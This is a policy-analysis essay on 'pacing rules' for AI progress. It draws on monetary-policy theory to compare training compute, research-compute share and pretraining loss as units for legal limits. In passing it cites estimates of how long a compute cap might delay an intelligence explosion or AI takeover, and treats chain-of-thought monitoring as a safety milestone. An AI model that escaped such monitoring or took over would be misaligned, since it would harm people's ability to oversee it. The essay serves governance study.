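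Drafters can allow for a known delay of 12 months by setting the trigger three doublings early. They can't do this if the delay might last anywhere from 6 to 24 months, since the hidden progress would then range from one and a half doublings to six. Milton Friedman similarly argued that the money supply should grow at a constant rate, rather than be adjusted to current conditions, because monetary policy works with long and variable lags. William Poole (1970), in *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model*, noted that Friedman's case depends more on the inability to predict the state of the economy when a measure takes effect than on the lag itself.

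### Whether to fix the input or the output

Central banks want stable prices and high employment but can't set either directly. *Intermediate Targets and Indicators for Monetary Policy* (Davis, 1990) sets out the terms economists use for the steps in between. An instrument is something the central bank controls directly, such as its purchases and sales of securities, and the ultimate target is the outcome it wants. An intermediate target, such as the quantity of money, lies between them and is useful only if the bank can control it reasonably well and it relates predictably to the ultimate target. An indicator only provides information about where the economy is heading. In a pacing rule, a cap on training compute would be an instrument, a capability index could be an intermediate target, and the ultimate target is for institutions to keep up with AI progress.

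Davis thinks an announced intermediate target has two main advantages: the public can check whether the central bank has kept to it, and it constrains officials who might otherwise give in to short-term temptation. Critics object that policymakers would do better to use everything they know in pursuit of the ultimate target. Davis calls the logic of this objection "impeccable" but thinks it misses those advantages, which also apply to AI. A regulator told only to keep progress slow enough for institutions to keep up would have no number to enforce and would face pressure to relax with every promising new model.

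Poole asked whether a central bank should fix the interest rate or the quantity of money, since it cannot set both independently. If the bank knew exactly how the economy worked, the choice would make no difference, because each interest rate would correspond to exactly one quantity of money. The choice matters when there are surprises. Suppose households and companies suddenly spend more. If the quantity of money is fixed, interest rates rise and dampen the boom, but if the interest rate is fixed, nothing restrains it. Now suppose people suddenly want to hold more money for reasons unrelated to spending. If the quantity is fixed, interest rates rise and hurt the economy unnecessarily, whereas a bank that fixes the rate just supplies the extra money. The bank should therefore fix the quantity if surprises come mainly from spending, and the interest rate if they come mainly from the demand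 for money.

Poole measured the cost of each policy by the expected square of the gap between actual and desired national income. Write σᵤ² for the variance of surprises in spending and σᵥ² for that of surprises in money demand. If the two are unrelated, the costs are:

- interest rate fixed: σᵤ²
- quantity of money fixed: (b₂²σᵤ² + a₁²σᵥ²) / (a₁b₁ + b₂)²

a₁ is the response of spending to the interest rate, and b₁ and b₂ are the responses of money demand to income and to the interest rate. In the second expression, the multiplier on σᵤ² is less than one, which is the dampening effect, but σᵥ² now adds to the loss. The comparison therefore depends on the slopes as well as on which kind of surprise is larger.

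The best policy in Poole's model usually keeps a set relation between the two quantities instead of fixing either one. If the central bank knows the slopes and variances, this policy is never worse than the simple ones. But it requires more of this knowledge, and Poole warned that a combination based on intuition may be worse than either simple policy. In *Targets and Instruments of Monetary Policy*, a survey of later work, Benjamin Friedman (1988) credits Poole's analysis with showing that such choices are inescapably empirical. The data do not always settle them, however. In *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Macroeconometric Model*, Fair (1987) simulated both simple policies in a model of the American economy and found that they stabilized total output about equally well, although fixing the money supply made stock prices and some components of output much more volatile.

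To apply this idea to AI with a simple model, suppose a regulator wants capability to grow by a set number of doublings a year, and that this growth is the sum of growth in an input, such as training compute, and the contribution of algorithmic progress (improvements in method). The regulator can control the input exactly but can only guess at future algorithmic progress. If it limits the input, it subtracts the algorithmic progress it expects from its goal to set the limit, and misses the goal by the error in that forecast. If it limits the output, capability, companies may continue until measured capability reaches the goal, and the regulator misses by the measurement error. It should limit the input if forecast errors vary less than measurement errors, and the output otherwise.

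Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is two doublings a year and better methods contribute 1.6 on average, so the input may grow by 0.4. If the standard deviation is 0.5 doublings for algorithmic surprises and 0.8 for measurement errors, limiting the input works better over a single year than limiting measured capability. Over three years, limiting measured capability works better. Algorithmic surprises accumulate, and if each year's is independent of the last, the standard deviation of their total grows to 0.87. The standard deviation of measurement errors stays at 0.8, because the level of capability is measured afresh each time. An input limit that nobody revises is therefore less suitable for a three-year law than a one-year comparison suggests.

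The typical miss falls further, to 0.42 doublings, if the regulator estimates one year's capability growth as a weighted average of the two methods, with 72 percent of the weight on the input. As in Poole's model, this requires knowing how large the two kinds of error are. It also assumes that their size does not depend on the rule, which experience with monetary policy gives good reason to doubt.

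### Goodhart's law

In 1970, economists at the Bank of England, where Charles Goodhart was an adviser, found that they could use incomes and interest rates to predict how much money people would hold. The Bank argued that it could therefore control the quantity of money through interest rates alone, and it removed direct limits on bank lending in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, the broad measure of money grew far faster than the relation implied. Goodhart's *Whither Now?* (1997) attributes much of this growth to the policy change itself. Banks now competed for deposits and offered such high interest that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Such a loan raises the money figures without anyone spending more.

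Similar relations failed in most developed countries in those years. Goodhart noticed that the worst failure in each country almost always involved the measure of money its central bank had chosen as its main indicator. He turned this into a joking footnote in a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The footnote said that a pattern that has held in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it to control something, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this version to AI benchmarks.

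A second episode is closer to a pacing rule. In the 1970s the Bank had restricted the growth of interest-bearing deposits, and banks learned to route business around the restriction. Margaret Thatcher's government then made the growth of broad money its central economic target. When the restriction ended in the summer of 1980, the Bank expected the hidden business to return to the official figures and raise broad money by a little over 2 percent in a month. It rose by nearly 5 percent. No matching surge in national income followed, so the jump was a poor guide to the economy. The figure had understated banks' business for years, and the officials responsible for it did not know by how much.

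AI companies now want high benchmark scores, and they can game the tests by training on data that includes the questions or by publishing only their best results. A limit on scores would reward low ones, so a company might hold a model's performance down during the official test. A limit on compute would instead encourage companies to move researchers from scaling up to finding better methods. In the simple model above, the first response makes measured capability too low on average, and the second makes algorithmic progress faster than expected. Both are worse than random errors because they go in the same direction every year. If gaming hid half a doubling a year, a three-year law would miss one and a half doublings.

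Goodhart's law is a tendency whose strength varies. Davis thought that targeting a measure of money "may or may not" spoil it as an indicator, but saw a clearer danger for market prices, because traders who know that officials are watching a price will change how they trade. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model people who can alter the data about themselves at a known cost, and find that the resulting distortion depends on how that cost rises. They also show that a forecaster who knows the costs can choose a formula that accounts for the expected manipulation. For a pacing rule, this suggests choosing a unit that is expensive to falsify, and estimating before the law passes what it would cost a company to change the measurement without slowing down.

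### Six tests for a unit

These arguments yield six tests.

- A unit matches what institutions notice if it moves together with the lost jobs, injuries and complaints that set legislatures, courts and labor markets in motion.
- It gives early warning if it moves before those effects appear, ideally by as long as the institution takes to respond. For a three-year law that means 36 months.
- It is controllable if a company can tell in advance whether its next step will exceed the limit, and can stop in time.
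- It is verifiable if an outsider can check the number without relying on the company's word. This test can carry too much weight. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, thresholds direct attention to what people can measure, even where that captures only part of the risk.
- It resists gaming if the cheapest way for a company to stay under the limit is to slow down.
- It has a stable conversion if the slope g′ stays roughly constant, or at least changes predictably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a failure of this test, in which algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for any given level of capability.

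A unit is unlikely to do well on all six, because the first two tend to conflict. Institutions notice changes in jobs and injuries, but these come at the end of a chain that begins with chips and training runs. A unit from the start of the chain gives more warning and is easier to control, but more can change between it and the effects that matter, so its conversion into those effects is less stable.

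How serious a failure is depends on the unit's role. A company can't be sure of keeping to a limit in a unit it can't control, but a regulator could still use that unit as an indicator of when to tighten a limit set in another unit. Poor verifiability is harder to work around, because a false number is equally misleading in both roles.

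## Training compute and the share of compute spent on research

Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), lies near the start of the chain that runs from chips to jobs. For language models, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on, usually words or parts of words. For each token, the computer multiplies by every parameter once and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

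If a company keeps those two numbers secret, outsiders can estimate training compute from its hardware instead. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

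### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1's training compute is between the European and American thresholds.

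In the research group Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch projects that if current trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The American laws will therefore cover more and more models without slowing their development.

To turn a threshold into a pacing rule, a legislature would have to forbid training runs above it and set a schedule for raising it. Over the term of a three-year law, a ceiling that doubled every year would rise eightfold, while training compute growing at its recent rate would rise 125-fold.

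### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more operations. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and at least every three months. This limited how far a model could advance between tests but did not limit how fast it could advance.

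Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times. The version in effect since July 2026 has a threshold for the speed of progress, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

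Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders sometimes check these reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

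A threshold on speed is harder to apply than one on compute. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If the threshold were twice the earlier pace, whether Anthropic had crossed it would depend on the method used.

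### The case for limiting training compute

A company decides how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and can stop the run at any point. It can't set capability in advance in the same way, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until someone tests it. Large runs are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of electricity and many expensive chips from a few manufacturers.

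Limiting compute might also slow progress more than simple arithmetic suggests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. This can happen if finding better methods depends on growing compute. As a partial test, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and at the same rate in both families. This supports the assumed link between compute and ability, but can't show how quickly researchers would find new methods if compute stopped growing.

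### Progress that training compute misses

OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI concentrating on the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, with a smaller model. A regulator that measured progress by the training compute of OpenAI's newest model would have recorded a decline. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the drop in compute was probably temporary, but a pacing rule also has to work in years when training compute falls.

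A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Estimates of training compute usually count only the operations for the small model, although it could not exist without the larger one. A law would have to specify whether the larger model's compute counts, and how to divide it if many small models are trained on its outputs.

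The count also leaves out inference, so a company under a training cap could still have its models try many solutions to each problem and keep the best, or run more copies of them as researchers.

A training-compute rule might miss much of an acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain that acceleration, and it tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

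### How far AI could advance under a frozen cap

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that better algorithms and training data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, counting the later stages of training. The 80 percent interval is a factor of 2 to 50 a year, and the article warns that the guess might change from day to day.

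If a law froze training compute for 36 months and methods kept improving tenfold a year, effective compute would rise 1,000-fold. Other estimates give very different results:

- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds much slower gains from new algorithms than most earlier work. Epoch AI converts its results into 2.23-fold a year for large training runs.
- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* arrives at about 3.5-fold a year, close to three widely quoted figures of about three- or fourfold that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects and questions.
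- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability, has a central estimate of sixfold and a range from no gain at all to 50-fold.
- *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. The 60-fold figure in its title is a weighted average, and the median is 16-fold.

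| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after 36 months with training compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 8× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23× | 11× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 43× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 216× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1,000× |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 125,000× |
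| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60× | 216,000× |

Training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, so effective compute grows 50-fold. Freezing training compute would therefore slow progress to 59 percent of its original speed, measured in doublings of effective compute per year. To reach half speed, companies would have to make their training runs 29 percent smaller every year.

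These calculations assume that methods would improve as quickly under a freeze, which is doubtful because some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few old discoveries at larger scale, and that part would stop under a frozen cap.

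The experiments behind this argument used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for large runs extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude. A cap would also hold compute at today's scale, where a newly discovered scale-dependent method could still bring its full benefit. Capabilities had improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the easier explanation. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers how much the effect matters for AI systems that improve their own software, and guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would be too short a time for growing scale to inflate the figures much.

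The tenfold guess could also be too low by now, because it predates most of the acceleration that METR found. If gains from methods alone were doubling twice as often as in February, they would reach 100-fold a year, or a million-fold over three years. A freeze would presumably prevent some of that, but nobody has measured how much.

### The falling price of a benchmark score

Another Epoch AI figure looks similar but measures the cost of running a model, which does not directly indicate how much compute is needed to train one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score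 for 0.04 cents a question.

Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices can fall because a smaller model becomes good enough, chips get cheaper, or a competitor forces a company to accept a lower profit. How fast they fall also depends on how long ago AI first reached a given score. Prices fall about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Cubing 13 to predict effective compute over a three-year law would therefore be wrong, even though the answer, about 2,200, looks plausible beside the others.

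An employer who can't justify paying 30 cents for an answer from an AI model may be willing to pay a fraction of a cent. Cheaper answers can therefore change people's jobs even if the best models stop improving.

### Limiting the share spent on research

Companies discover better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. After accounting for this added compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, whereas METR attributes 80 percent. If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute would address much of the acceleration that a limit on training runs would miss.

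The most detailed plan for such a limit is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and move most of it away from capabilities research. The disclosures involve four steps.

1. Logging. The company records every job on its chips, measured in hours of chip time. Each entry includes who started the job and, depending on the type of work, the model and data it used. Entries for customer use also note whether the results feed into training.
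2. Classification. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. People and AI systems then decide which jobs count as capabilities research. The category includes anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle.
3. Disclosure. Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes some of the projects it did not count as capabilities research, say 30, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
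4. Audit. An independent auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it through a channel that punishes false reports, such as their financial statements.

Their example shows a company before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
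| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The hardest step is classifying research as safety or capabilities. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning, for instance, might make the model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is difficult, but think it matters less as long as no exempt work greatly improves capabilities. Lifland and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem in their August proposal by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share, so that a company that counted capabilities research as safety research would have to reveal it to competitors.

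Dean and Larsen also warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, for example by using computers outside the accounts or mislabeling its research. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with further safeguards. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 19 percent of its compute for capabilities research might really be using 25 percent.

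Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any pacing rule needs verified disclosure of how companies allocate their compute, because a company could do whatever the rule forbids on chips that auditors can't see. Lifland also prefers slowing research to only delaying training runs, because researchers would keep improving their methods during a delay, and the next permitted run could then deliver the accumulated progress all at once.

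#### What a one-year delay assumes

In the blog version of their proposal (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They say they are not very confident in any detail of their plan. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

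An estimate like this depends on how much research slows when it loses compute, and on how soon the explosion would otherwise come. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent leaves it with 23 percent of its former compute. If labor stays the same, progress continues at 52 percent of its former speed, and the delay is a year if the explosion was otherwise about 13 months away. But AIs that do research run on the same chips, so labor could fall too. If it fell by as much as compute, progress would continue at only 23 percent of its former speed, and the delay would be a year if the explosion was otherwise just under four months away.

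Under the first of these assumptions, the explosion would come about 25 months after the cap began. A law that took three years to take effect would come about 11 months too late, even if it were proposed on the day the cap began. The delay would also be shorter if a company outside the cap reached the explosion first.

#### A fixed share of a growing total

A cap on research's share of compute still lets the amount of research grow with the company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At fourfold growth, a company that cut its research share from 64 to 19 percent would be spending as much on capabilities research as before the cut within 11 months. By the end of a three-year law, it would be spending 19 times as much as before the cut, or eight times as much at threefold growth. It would still always have less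 research compute than it would without the cap.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on the total compute used for research, with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate cap on single training runs. The hard cap would stop research compute from growing beyond a fixed total, although researchers would still get more out of each operation. The think tank IFP proposes a looser form of pacing, in which companies would move resources from risky automated research to safety or deployment. IFP accepts that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

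The source of compute for safety research also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice. In the main version of the model, moving compute from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research does at most one percentage point better. But taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, so it gives legislatures and courts no extra time. A law meant to give them more time has to limit capabilities research itself, not just set a minimum share of compute for safety research.

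### How compute does on the six tests

Training compute is the easiest unit to control, and it gives early warning, since a company has to order chips and plan a run well before the new model affects anyone. The share of compute spent on research is nearly as easy to control, because the company schedules its own jobs, but it is harder to verify, because auditors have to judge the purpose of the work as well as count the operations.

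Both units are easy to game. A company can get around a cap on training runs by using better methods or more inference. A cap on research compute blocks some of these workarounds, but gives companies an incentive to define safety research broadly.

Neither training compute nor the share of compute spent on research measures something that legislatures, courts or workers notice directly. A worker who loses a job to AI has no reason to care whether the model took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations to train, and a court needs an injury in either case. Electricity is the closest to an exception, since voters complain about bills that they blame on data centers. But data centers use power both to train models and to serve customers, so moving compute from one to the other would do little to change those bills.

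The move could give safety researchers more time but also speed up changes in the labor market, leaving workers less time to adjust. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get more than twice as much compute as before. Models would improve more slowly, but companies could use many more copies of the existing ones.

Compute does worst on stable conversion. If a law froze training compute for three years, effective compute would still double between three and 17 times, according to Epoch AI's interval. Much of this uncertainty is about the average rate of improvement, so the errors don't cancel out from one year to the next.

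## Pretraining loss, also called perplexity

Unlike a cap on training compute, a limit on pretraining loss accounts for better methods. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, so it falls whether a company uses more chips, finds a better design or cleans up its data. The two units already diverge. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is below the compute threshold in California's and New York's laws.

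### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 5 percent after "I", "like" 20 percent after "I really", and "chocolate" 10 percent after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

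loss = (−ln 0.05 − ln 0.20 − ln 0.10) / 3 = (3.00 + 1.61 + 2.30) / 3 = 2.30

For a text of N tokens, the general formulas are:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

In the example, perplexity is e^2.30, or about 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call the loss "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity".

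Small differences in loss add up over a long text. Over 100 tokens of computer code, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual code about three million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does. A better predictor also allows better compression, because a compression program can use fewer bits for tokens that the model rates as likely. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10 bits.

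### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed using them to set limits. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If that is right, the loss tracks the source of new abilities. It also stays useful for longer than tests of particular skills, which become uninformative once models solve nearly all the problems.

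OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the test text has been internal OpenAI code that the company keeps out of its training data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main figures and the abilities that Pachocki connects with them. The third column of the table below converts each loss into the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token.

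| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
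| Next expected window | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki says that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research itself as early as 2027, and doubts that methods for monitoring AI would improve as fast.

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the passage. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (using a program to check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Once developers reached the milestone, they would agree on the next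 limit.

This is a safety gate more than a speed limit, because it has no time period. To turn it into a pacing rule, a legislature would have to add a schedule, such as a maximum fall in loss per year.

A company would be able to follow such a schedule fairly easily, because it can forecast the loss of a large training run from smaller ones, check the loss during the run, and stop before crossing the limit. Tests for particular abilities give less warning that a model is approaching a limit.

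#### The difficulties Pachocki concedes

Pachocki names four difficulties with the measure. One is that companies can't compare their figures, because each measures on its own data. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's into 1,500, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was easy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could fairly easily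 put together a shared set of test texts for all the leading companies.

The loss also doesn't show what a model can do. Someone who learns that a model has reached a loss of 0.70 can't tell whether it can design a virus or run a company. The table describes abilities after the fact, and as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody predicted which would appear at which loss. Converting a loss into anything that matters to institutions is therefore a guess.

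Pachocki also accepts that the loss misses improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering it.

The last difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If the lowest possible loss were 0.40, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 17 percent of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.60, the same fall would remove 38 percent. A rule that let the loss fall by a fixed amount each year might therefore permit larger and larger advances as models approached the minimum, and regulators wouldn't know how close the models were.

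### Whether the curve is real

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that, across OpenAI's 13 published figures, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

A legislature that wanted to halve the pace of progress would have to decide which of these rates to halve. At half the old rate, 0.011 a year, a company starting from 0.76 would need more than five years to reach 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's window. At half the new rate, 0.078 a year, it would need about nine months. Over a three-year law, the first limit would permit a fall of 0.03 and the second a fall of 0.23, which is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved the mathematical problems.

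The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI made the measurements, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The blog considers this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of held-out text. It also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected the figures for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. The new method generally produces fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the change could have hidden some real progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the sudden drop two years later.

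Ord also made a more specific criticism on X. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they might have improved faster at predicting code than at predicting other text. To check how much the choice of text matters, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the losses of 19 openly available models on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other material. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the paper's main result barely changed with the choice of text. This makes the criticism less likely to be decisive, although OpenAI may have changed its training data in ways that the makers of open models did not.

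Training data is still a concern. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and datasets from different years in small experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because their models had trained on different data, Patel and Han judged them by question-answering tests instead of loss on a fixed text. OpenAI's curve, however, uses loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different data.

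### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve. He called the loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

#### Loss misses reinforcement learning

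Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

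Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, so they don't show how much progress a loss limit would miss in general. Ivanov's data on 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, give an estimate. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent) would have continued without any improvement in loss.

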